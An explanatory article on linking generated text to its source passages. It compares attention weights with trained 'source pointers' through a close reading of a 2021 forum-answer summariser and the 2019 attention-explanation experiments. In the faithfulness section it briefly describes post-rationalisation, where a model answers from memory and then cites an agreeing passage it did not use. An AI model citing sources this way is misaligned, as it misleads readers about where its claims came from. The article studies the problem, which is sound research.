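# Predicting the source passage behind generated text, compared with attention as an explanation

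## How models write from a source, and what counts as explaining the text

Source attribution is the task of linking machine-written text to the passage that supports it. It matters when a language model writes from a *source*, such as a news article to summarise, a forum thread, or a few documents returned by a search engine. A reader may want to check a sentence of the output, and an engineer may want to know why the model produced it. Both would like to see the relevant *span*, a continuous stretch of the source from a few words to several sentences long.

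One way to find the source span is to look at the model's attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one word's internal representation contributes to another's. Another is to train the model to predict the span directly, as an extra output alongside the text. This prediction is called a *source pointer*. A 2021 paper on summarising forum answers presented source pointers as an interpretable output that goes beyond attention. By then, researchers had been arguing for two years over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Judging the paper's claim requires a rough understanding of how these models produce text and a clear idea of what "explain" means.

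### Writing one token at a time

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. Each round is called a *decoding step*.

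During training on existing text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. Because the loss depends only on that probability, it is the same whether the model copied the correct word from the source or had already memorised it.

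The transformer, the design behind most current language models, originally had two parts. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), an *encoder* reads the whole source and produces one vector per source token. A *decoder* then writes the output, using those vectors and what it has written so far at each step. Most large language models have since dropped the encoder. These *decoder-only* models take the instructions, the source and their own unfinished answer as one sequence and continue it.

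*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift from encoder-decoder to decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any failing of the older design. It also explains that an encoder-decoder model has three separate attention modules, which relate source to source, output to output, and output to source, while a decoder-only model uses a single module for everything. An encoder-decoder model therefore has some attention weights that cover only the source. In a decoder-only model, the weights are spread across the source, the instructions and the half-written answer.

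The system can supply the source instead of the user. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the model's input. BM25, a common search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words.

### What an attention weight is

For every token, the model computes three vectors. Barolo glosses the *query* as what information the token needs, the *key* as what it offers, and the *value* as the information itself. Take a decoder about to write its next token, with query $q$, and let source token $i$ have key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. The attention weight on that source token is

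$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with that length. The rest of the formula is the *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result that the model passes on is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.

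Suppose the source is "Ferry leaves Tuesday", the decoder has written "The boat departs on", and $d_k$ is 4. If the query's dot products with the three keys are 0, 2 and 4, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives 0, 1 and 2. Exponentiating gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09 on "Ferry", 0.24 on "leaves" and 0.67 on "Tuesday".

A weight of 0.67 on "Tuesday" in the source does not show that this word is two thirds of the reason the model is about to write "Tuesday", although Vaswani and colleagues suggested that more interpretable models might be a "side benefit" of attention. The model multiplies each weight by a value vector, so if the vector for "Tuesday" is close to zero, even a weight of 0.67 contributes almost nothing. Bastings and Filippova (2020) also point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a weight reflects only one point in the computation,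 by which time the representation of a word may already include information from other words. The vector at the third source position represents "Tuesday" at the bottom of the network, but several layers up it may carry a good deal of information about ferries.

Explaining a transformer's output by its attention also requires choosing which weights to read. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The 2017 model had six decoder layers, each with eight heads looking at the source, so it produced 48 separate lists of source weights at every decoding step. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports "hundreds or even thousands" of heads in current models. One can average the heads, take the largest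 weight or use a single layer, and each choice can favour a different word. The older recurrent classifiers at the centre of the dispute over attention had only one attention mechanism, and so only one list of weights to interpret.

Much of the attention weight in large models doesn't fall on content. Barbero and colleagues found that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. They argue that this helps the model by keeping its many layers from blending all the tokens together. They also examined a head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the first token, whose value vector is the smallest of those they plotted. A large weight on such a small vector has almost no effect, so this is an example of the "Tuesday" problem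 in a real model.

Some recent designs remove the word-by-word weights. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a model that compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. In some of its layers, a new token then draws on only a small selection of those entries. Outside a short window of recent text, each weight in this model applies to a block of tokens. An extra learned term in the softmax's denominator also lets a head's weights add up to less than 1, even to nearly 0. As Tan, Shen and colleagues explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), *linear attention* folds all the preceding text into a running state, so individual past tokens can no longer be retrieved directly. Such layers have no weight per source token to inspect. Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 model releases and found that attention designs are growing more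 varied, although the strongest open models still keep some direct access to individual tokens.

### Predicting a span

Source pointers have a different ancestor, in question answering. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset contains about 100,000 questions in which the answer is a stretch of a given passage, so a system only has to find where the answer starts and where it ends. *BERT* (2018), a paper on an encoder-only model of that name, does this with two learned vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. If $T_i$ is the encoder's final vector for token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

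$$P_i = \frac{\exp(S \cdot T_i)}{\sum_j \exp(S \cdot T_j)}$$

and the same formula with $E$ gives the end. A span from token $i$ to token $j$ scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the system outputs the highest-scoring span that doesn't end before it starts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same method as one start score and one end score per token.

Suppose a system is given the passage "The ferry leaves on Tuesday" and asked when the ferry leaves. The word "on" has a start score of 3 and an end score of 0, "Tuesday" has a start score of 2 and an end score of 4, and every other word scores below zero on both. Then "on Tuesday" gets 3 + 4 = 7 and "Tuesday" alone gets 2 + 4 = 6, so the system answers "on Tuesday".

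Like attention weights, the start probabilities are positive numbers that come from a softmax over the tokens of a passage and add up to 1. But the two are trained differently. In span prediction, a person has marked the correct answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probabilities on the correct start and end, so it rises when the model gives those positions less probability. Ordinary training has no correct answer for an attention weight and adjusts the weights in whatever way helps predict the next token.

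A source pointer applies this kind of training to writing. The marked span is now an *evidence label*, the passage that supports what the model is writing, and the loss for missing it becomes an *auxiliary loss*, added to the usual next-token loss. Some systems choose among whole sentences instead of scoring starts and ends. Training on evidence labels gives the pointer a definite meaning, which attention weights lack. But it doesn't by itself make the text depend on the span, because a model could become very good at finding the supporting passage and still write from something else.

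### Support, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a user asks a retrieval-augmented model for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved passages states that it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this case because the model could have produced this output in two ways. It may have taken the answer from the passage. Or it may have memorised the fact in training, answered from memory, and then cited a passage that happened to agree, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*.

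The passage supports the answer either way, because *support* is a relation between two texts. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this relation as "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement *s* is attributable to a part *P* of some source if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's running example, *P* gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a hearer can calculate his age from the dates, even though *P* doesn't state it. Before testing "He was 25 years old", the judge must use the conversation to fill in who "he" was and what time the sentence refers to.

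The definition doesn't require the source to be correct. If the passage had given the wrong year of birth, the resulting wrong age would still have been attributable to it. The definition also doesn't refer to the model, so one could apply the test to a sentence without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Entailment models*, which predict whether one text follows from another, automate a rough version of the test, and many evaluations of citations rely on them.

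The two histories of "Berlin" differ in *faithfulness*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and its *plausibility* as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". As an explanation of the answer, the citation is faithful in the first history and unfaithful in the second. It is equally plausible in both, because a reader who checks the passage will be satisfied either way. Deleting the passage and checking whether the model still answers "Berlin" would not conclusively distinguish the two histories, since a model might use the passage when it is there and fall back on memory when it isn't.

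A passage may also lead the model to write a sentence that the passage doesn't support, for instance because the model misread it. Wallat and colleagues would not count a citation of that passage as faithful, because their definition requires support as well as causal influence. Separating support from influence seems more useful, since someone tracing an error wants to find the passage that led to it.

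Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-marked answers as a test of faithfulness, since it measures whether the explanation matches what people think the model should have used. Evidence labels are human-marked answers or automatic stand-ins for them. A source pointer that agrees with these labels nine times out of ten does well on support and probably on plausibility, but its faithfulness is still an open question.

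Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer. Whether an explanation helps a reader therefore has to be tested separately from whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think no method can be perfectly faithful, and would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

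Summarisation researchers often call a *summary* faithful when it agrees with its source, a property less ambiguously called *factual consistency*. Rashkin and colleagues quote instructions that tell annotators to mark a sentence "unfaithful" if the source doesn't express its content. Wallat and colleagues note that some authors use "answer faithfulness" for the support a citation gives. These uses of the term don't concern how the model arrived at its text. A summariser can be factually consistent in every sentence even if its source pointers don't identify the passages it used, and a faithful pointer may identify the passage behind a false sentence.

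## The 2021 answer summariser that predicts its source sentence

The claim that source pointers go beyond attention comes from *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on summarising all the replies to a question on Yahoo! Answers so that the summary covers their different views instead of promoting one best answer. Summarisers of this kind sometimes write things that nobody in the thread said. Earlier work had suggested that this happens when the decoder behaves like a general language model and stops drawing on the source. To address this, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues made the model predict, at every decoding step, which source sentence was relevant to what it was writing.

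The researchers expected predicting the source sentence to improve factual consistency and to provide "a potential interpretable output" that "goes beyond using attention for interpretation". The comparison with attention takes up half a sentence and cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). That paper tested recurrent classifiers and argued that attention can serve as an explanation, so the claim has to rest on the summariser paper's own method and results.

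### Summaries made out of answers

Nobody had written multi-view summaries for these threads, so the team built them automatically. A relevance classifier first removed answer sentences unrelated to the question, only 16% of the total. A clustering program then grouped the remaining sentences by meaning. For each group with at least two members, the team made the most central sentence a bullet point in the target summary and deleted it from the input. The model therefore has to reproduce a forum user's deleted sentence from the similar ones left in the thread.

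Filtering left 96,701 threads, with 88,512 for training, 4,032 for validation and 4,157 for testing. Annotators checked 400 summaries and judged that 370 covered the answers reasonably well.

Deleting the central sentence makes the task harder, as the team intended, but it also means a source pointer can lead to a sentence that resembles the generated one without supporting it. In the paper's example thread, someone has found a puppy less than six weeks old and asks what to feed it. One target bullet says to call the vet and tell them how old the puppy is, while one of the remaining answers says only to call a vet and ask. The team removed targets that an entailment model classified as contradicting the source, and tried to exclude threads whose targets mention names missing from it. Neither filter catches an extra detail that doesn't contradict the source or add a name, so some targets probably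 contain statements that no remaining sentence supports.

### The pointer loss

The team started from BART, an encoder-decoder transformer pretrained to restore corrupted text, and gave it the question followed by the answers. For each source token $i$, BART's encoder produces a final vector $h_{e,i}$ of 1,024 numbers. At each decoding step $t$, the decoder produces a final vector $h_{d,t}$ of the same length, which the model uses to compute the probability of each possible next token.

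The pointer adds two learned layers, $L_e$ for the encoder's vectors and $L_d$ for the decoder's. Each turns 1,024 numbers into 2,048, and the model cuts the result into two halves, one for finding where the relevant sentence starts and one for finding where it ends:

$$L_e(h_{e,i}) = [\,e_i^{\text{start}},\; e_i^{\text{end}}\,], \qquad L_d(h_{d,t}) = [\,d_t^{\text{start}},\; d_t^{\text{end}}\,]$$

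The score of source token $i$ as a start, and its score as an end, are inner products of the matching halves:

$$a_{t,i} = d_t^{\text{start}} \cdot e_i^{\text{start}}, \qquad b_{t,i} = d_t^{\text{end}} \cdot e_i^{\text{end}}$$

A softmax over the source tokens turns each list of scores into probabilities. If the sentence marked as relevant at step $t$ runs from token $u_t$ to token $v_t$, the pointer loss is the cross-entropy on those two positions, added up over the decoding steps:

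$$L_{\text{span}} = -\sum_t \left[ \log \frac{\exp(a_{t,u_t})}{\sum_i \exp(a_{t,i})} + \log \frac{\exp(b_{t,v_t})}{\sum_i \exp(b_{t,i})} \right]$$

BERT's question-answering method used one fixed start vector and one fixed end vector. The summariser's decoder computes new ones at every step, so the predicted source passage can change as it summarises the thread. The team also put special tokens between the source sentences and trained only on whole sentences, so the pointer in effect selects a sentence.

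Suppose the source has four tokens in two sentences, "Call vets" and "Warm milk", and the decoder is writing advice to ring a vet. To keep the arithmetic short, each half has two numbers instead of 1,024. The decoder's start half is (2, 0) and its end half is (0, 1).

| Source token | Encoder start half | Start score | Start probability | Encoder end half | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
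| Call | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.61 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| vets | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.68 |
| Warm | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.22 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.25 |

The correct start is "Call" and the correct end is "vets", so the loss at this step is $-\log 0.61 - \log 0.68 \approx 0.49 + 0.39 = 0.88$. The gradient for the decoder's start half is the probability-weighted average of the encoder's start halves minus the start half of the correct token. Here the gradient is (−0.28, 0.39). To reduce the loss, training moves this half in the opposite direction, closer to "Call" and further from the other tokens. The gradient also passes back through $L_d$ into the decoder and through $L_e$ into the encoder.

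The start probabilities have the same formula as attention weights, apart from a scaling factor. An attention head then uses its weights to mix value vectors, but the pointer has no value vectors. The pointer resembles an attention head that is trained to match a label and whose output isn't used to generate the text.

### Balancing three losses

The team combined the pointer loss with the ordinary next-token loss $L_{ml}$ and a reinforcement-learning loss $L_{rl}$:

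$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma_{rl} L_{rl} + \gamma_{ml} L_{ml} + \gamma_{\text{span}} L_{\text{span}}$$

For the reinforcement-learning part, the model writes two summaries of a thread. In one, $\hat{y}$, it always takes the most probable next token. In the other, $y^s$, it samples. A reward function $r$ gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

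where $x$ is the source. If the sampled summary earns 0.7 and the other 0.5, the bracket is −0.2, and the model lowers the loss by making the sampled summary more probable. If the sampled summary earns less, training makes it less probable.

There were three rewards. ROUGE-L measured word overlap with the target summary. Semantic area was higher for summaries whose sentences were more spread out in meaning. The entailment reward was the highest entailment probability that any single source sentence gave each summary sentence, averaged over the summary. When training with all three, the team alternated between them from one batch of examples to the next.

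When the team trained with only the pointer and next-token losses, they gave each a weight of 1. With rewards but no pointer, they gave the reinforcement-learning loss a weight of 0.9 and the next-token loss 0.1. When they combined all three, they kept the reinforcement-learning weight at 0.9, raised the next-token weight to 0.5 and set the pointer weight to 0.01. They explain that the auxiliary losses would otherwise have outweighed the main one.

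In the toy case, suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, so the next-token loss is 0.69. With equal weights, the pointer loss of 0.88 is the larger term. In the combined model, the next-token term is 0.35 and the pointer term is 0.009, about a fortieth as large.

### Labels from word overlap

BM25 supplied the evidence labels, with no hand annotation. For each sentence of the target summary, it scored every source sentence by the words the two shared. The highest-scoring source sentence became the evidence label for the whole target sentence, so every decoding step in it has the same label, whether the word is "the" or one essential to the advice.

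At the start of a sentence, the decoder hasn't yet written the words that will overlap with the label, so its vector has to contain information about what the model is going to write to predict the label. By the last token, most of the evidence is in the text already written. The team also tried predicting relevant sentences only at the end of each target sentence, with two other losses, and saw no significant improvement.

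Word overlap is easy to compute and, for news summaries, approximates human judgement fairly well. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) had expert annotators mark the article sentences that contributed to a summary. They ranked the sentences by several methods and measured mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every marked sentence ranks above every unmarked one. On summaries that mostly copied their articles, ranking by word overlap (ROUGE) scored 0.85, and ranking by the decoder's attention to the source, averaged over heads and layers, scored 0.35. On summaries with more rewording, the scores were 0.67 and 0.48. Averaged attention also did worse than LexRank, which ranks sentences by how central they are to the article, without using the summary.

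A pointer that learned to imitate word overlap well could therefore match human-marked evidence much better than averaged attention does. That would be an advantage, at least for finding supporting text, but word overlap alone already offers the same advantage.

Overlap does less well on a stricter task. In *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2020) asked people to match individual facts in news summaries with facts in the source documents. Matching by ROUGE had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, compared with 52 for a model trained on the task. F1 balances missed matches against false ones. ROUGE wrongly paired a statement about what two Cambodian opposition leaders wanted with one about the same leaders citing threats from Hun Sen, which shares the names but reports a different fact. Such errors are probably more common with forum answers, because everyone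 in a thread is replying to the same question with the same few words.

BM25 also returned exactly one sentence, even when a statement drew on several. In Suhara and Alikaniotis's more heavily reworded set of news summaries, each summary sentence had about three source sentences. Each bullet in the forum data began as one sentence by one user, but there may be no single remaining sentence that covers all of its content.

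### What the loss did to the summaries

Fabbri and colleagues measured factual consistency with the same entailment score they used as a reward, multiplied by 100. They also asked two annotators to rate three of the models' summaries of 50 threads on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Entailment score | Human rating of factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART baseline | 33.37 | 48.13 | 3.72 |
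| Pointer loss | 32.95 | 52.31 | not rated |
| Entailment reward | 33.05 | 56.68 | not rated |
| All three rewards | 33.54 | 51.18 | 4.13 |
| All three rewards and pointer loss | 33.21 | 56.99 | 4.24 |

Adding only the pointer loss to the baseline raised the score from 48.13 to 52.31, which is the clearest evidence that the loss helps. The pointer's labels come from BM25, so the loss doesn't train the model directly on the measure. The entailment reward raised the score by twice as much, but that reward is the same as the measure.

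The score rose from 51.18 to 56.99 when the pointer was added to the rewards, but this gain is harder to interpret. The next-token weight also rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and the pointer loss had a weight of only 0.01. No run used the rewards and the higher next-token weight without the pointer, so the 5.81-point gain can't be divided between the two changes. The combined model also scored only 0.31 points higher than the model trained with the entailment reward alone.

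Even less of the improvement in the human ratings can be credited to the pointer. Both models trained with rewards did significantly better than the baseline, but the further gain from 4.13 to 4.24 was not significant. The two annotators' consistency ratings correlated at 0.41, so 50 threads could easily have been too few to detect a small improvement. The annotators did not rate the model trained with the pointer loss alone.

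In one example from the paper, a 14-year-old asks whether to lose weight, and one answerer calculates a body mass index and says that the asker is not overweight but is "at risk for overweight". The model trained with only the rewards wrote that the asker was not at risk. The model trained with the pointer loss as well got this right, but it also wrote that having muscle would let the asker lose more weight than having fat would, which is not in any of the answers.

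The pointer also led the model to copy more. In the baseline and the rewards-only model, 13% of summary words were absent from the source, compared with 10% with the pointer. Fabbri and colleagues think the loss ties the decoder's vectors more closely to the encoder's and so encourages copying.

Copying alone can raise consistency scores. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained separate copies of BART on examples with different amounts of copying, and did nothing else to improve consistency. On how-to articles, one model took 87.6% of its words from the source, and annotators judged its summaries consistent 80.4% of the time. Another took 90.2% of its words from the source, and its summaries were judged consistent 91.1% of the time. The pointer increased copying by about the same amount. The datasets and rating scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly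 comparable, but a small shift towards copying could plausibly account for the pointer's whole effect on consistency. Such a shift can't explain the rewards' gain in human ratings, because the rewards-only model used as many new words as the baseline.

The entailment score seems to favour copying. For *AnswerSumm*, the project's next version, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2022) told professional linguists to summarise forum threads using only what the answers said. On a scale from 0 to 1, the linguists' summaries scored 0.46 and BART's scored 0.74. About 4% of the words in BART's summaries were new, compared with 21% in the linguists'. BART is unlikely to have been more careful than the linguists, and the team suggests that the measure may be less reliable when a summary rephrases its source.

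### Does the pointer explain the summary?

The evidence for interpretability is one table with five pairs of sentences, all from a single thread about work-life balance. Each pair has a sentence that the combined model generated and the source sentence that the pointer predicted at the end of that generated sentence.

Some pairs are reasonable. The model wrote that the trick is to go to work with the right attitude, and the pointer selected a user's remark that people go to work with the wrong one. Another summary sentence recommends a great book available at any book store, but its predicted source mentions a book that costs as little as $1.62 and does not mention its quality or book stores. A third summary sentence tells the reader to make "them both equal", and its predicted source is "Only then will they matter equally". The two share a word stem, but the source does not support the advice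 when read without the sentence that precedes it.

Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes writes related but unsupported text, and they suspect the BM25 labels are the cause. They may be right, but we can't tell from the pairs, because a pair can look bad either when the pointer chose the wrong sentence or when the model wrote something that no sentence in the thread supports. In the book example, the pointer may well have found the best sentence available.

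The paper doesn't report how often the pointer is correct. The BM25 procedure could have labelled the 4,157 test threads too, so the pointer's agreement with it would have been easy to calculate. The entailment score could provide another check, because it finds the source sentence most likely to support each summary sentence. The pointer could also have been compared with running BM25 directly on each summary sentence once the model had finished it. If the pointer only reproduces BM25's choice, its only advantage is that it identifies the source sentence a little earlier.

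The paper describes its loss as analogous to the evidence-finding in Kryściński, McCann and colleagues' *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which went further in its evaluation. They trained a classifier to decide whether a summary sentence agrees with an article and to mark the supporting span. Their training claims were altered copies of article sentences, so they knew where each claim came from and didn't have to guess from word overlap. Their evaluation still tested only whether the model could find supporting text, by comparing its spans with those marked by people who hadn't seen them. The model's span fell entirely within a person's span 65% of the time, and the overlap between them had an F1 score of 0.62.

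Fabbri and colleagues also did not compare the pointer with BART's attention, although BART has attention weights that cover only the source, which they could have summed by sentence. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a model that chooses between given options. For the 2021 summariser, "goes beyond" describes how the method differs from attention and is not based on a measurement.

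Better accuracy would not by itself make the pointer faithful, because the label records which source sentence shares the most words with a sentence some forum user wrote, and contains no information about what BART used. The predicted span also isn't used to generate the next token, so deleting $L_e$ and $L_d$ after training would not change the summaries. Some other summarisers of the period, as *Scoring Sentence Singletons and Pairs for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) notes, separated content selection from writing, which at least gives the selection a role in producing the text.

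However, the pointer and the next-token prediction both use the same decoder vector, which the pointer loss helped shape during training. That loss must have affected the writing, because it raised the entailment score in the pointer-only run. If training makes the decoder's state carry information about a particular source sentence, the words computed from that state seem likely to depend on that information to some extent.

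But this argument concerns only the average effect of training. It doesn't establish that the sentence predicted at a given step is the one the model used to generate the words at that step. Researchers who study *probes*, small models trained to read some property from a larger model's internal vectors, face the same problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) relays their warning that a probe can be highly accurate even if the larger model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The pointer is essentially a probe trained together with its model, which makes the information more likely to be there but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

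*Amnesic Probing* (2020) offers a more direct test, which measures how information influences a model's behaviour rather than whether a probe can extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure as removing the component of the internal vector that lies along the probe's direction and measuring how the output changes. For the summariser, this would mean erasing whatever distinguishes the predicted sentence from its closest alternative in the decoder's vector. If the next-token probabilities barely changed, the pointer would be reading information that wasn't needed to generate the text. If they did change, one would still have to check that the erasure hadn't also removed other useful information. Fabbri and colleagues suggested studying the pointer as a probe in future work.

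Another option is to change the labels. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) first measures whether each piece of outside information influenced the model's answer, then trains the model to report the result. Labels like these could teach a pointer which sentences the model used, whereas BM25 labels can only teach it which sentences resemble the output.

### The 2022 version

The loss function in *AnswerSumm* has a next-token term and a reinforcement-learning term, but no longer includes the pointer loss. *AnswerSumm* keeps the rewards for entailment and semantic area. It replaces Yahoo! Answers with threads from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and uses human annotations as its main data.

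Ten linguists annotated 4,631 threads. For each thread, a linguist marked the sentences relevant to the question, grouped them by topic, summarised each group and combined the summaries into one. On 250 threads that the team assigned more than once, agreement about which sentences were relevant had a Fleiss kappa of 0.25 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which Fabbri and colleagues call fair. A classifier trained on the relevance marks reached an F1 score of only 0.49, which they attribute partly to how subjective the choice is.

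The linguists judged relevance to a question before any summary existed, so their agreement isn't an upper limit on how well people could agree about source pointers. Suhara and Alikaniotis's annotators read the finished summary before marking the sentences that contributed to it, and their agreement was 0.8 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. News articles may also be easier to judge than forum threads. Still, it looks much easier to say where a given statement came from than which parts of a thread belong in a summary.

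The linguists' third step produced something close to the evidence labels that the 2021 project lacked. Each short summary comes with the group of sentences, about 3.4 on average, that a person wrote it from. These groups could train a pointer, or at least test one, but the 2022 experiments use them only to train and evaluate summarisers.

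## The 2019 experiments on attention in text classifiers

The 2021 summariser paper claimed to go beyond attention, and cited one side of an earlier dispute. Three papers published between February and August 2019 had tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and they reached conflicting conclusions. All three studied classifiers rather than models that write text. A classifier reads a text and chooses a label for it, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

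Most of these classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a text word by word in both directions. For each word $t$ it produces a vector $h_t$, called a *hidden state*, which can contain information about every other word in the text. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$. With two possible labels, the model then computes the probability of the positive one as

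$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only one layer comes between the weights and the prediction, so attention ought to be easier to interpret here than in a transformer.

### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that faithfully explain predictions to correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. They also expected that changing the weights would change the prediction, because otherwise the changed weights would be an equally plausible explanation of it.

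To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The *gradient* measures how much the prediction would change if the word's input vector changed slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. *Leave-one-out* deletes the word and measures the change in the prediction. They ranked the words of each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, $\tau$ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

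The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model in which each $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. The table gives average correlations for some tasks, with a range where the averages differed between labels.

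| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, context-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
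| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Attention did much better in the context-free model on every task. Jain and Wallace think it did worse in the LSTM because the LSTM computes attention over hidden states, which may mix information from many words, while a heat map displays the weights over the original words.

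"Attention is not Explanation" also considers whether unimportant words, whose ranking is more or less arbitrary, were lowering the correlations. If so, the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But in the LSTM, those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues contested it in *Order in the Court* (2021). They compared several newer importance measures with attention and with each other, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. In the LSTM, the newer measures had an average $\tau$ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention, much as Jain and Wallace would predict. In DistilBERT, the averages were 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention. On sentence sentiment,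 the $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two of the newer measures, fell from 0.87 in the LSTM to 0.05 in DistilBERT.

If low agreement disqualified a method, at most one of the methods tested on DistilBERT could be good, and we couldn't tell which. Neely and colleagues conclude that correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. Jain and Wallace had said that they didn't regard gradients as the ground truth. Their correlations show that an attention heat map in an LSTM is a poor guide to which words the prediction is sensitive to, but they don't show which ranking better reflects why the model made its prediction.

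### Finding different weights with the same prediction

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained model, keeping its hidden states fixed. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when the model had put most of its attention on one word.

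They then searched for the most different weights they could find. They measured the distance between the original weights $\alpha$ and the new weights $\tilde\alpha$ by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \log\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t}{2}$$

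which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The search maximised this distance while trying to keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. It often found weights close to the maximum distance.

In one negative review, the model put a lot of attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found attention weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

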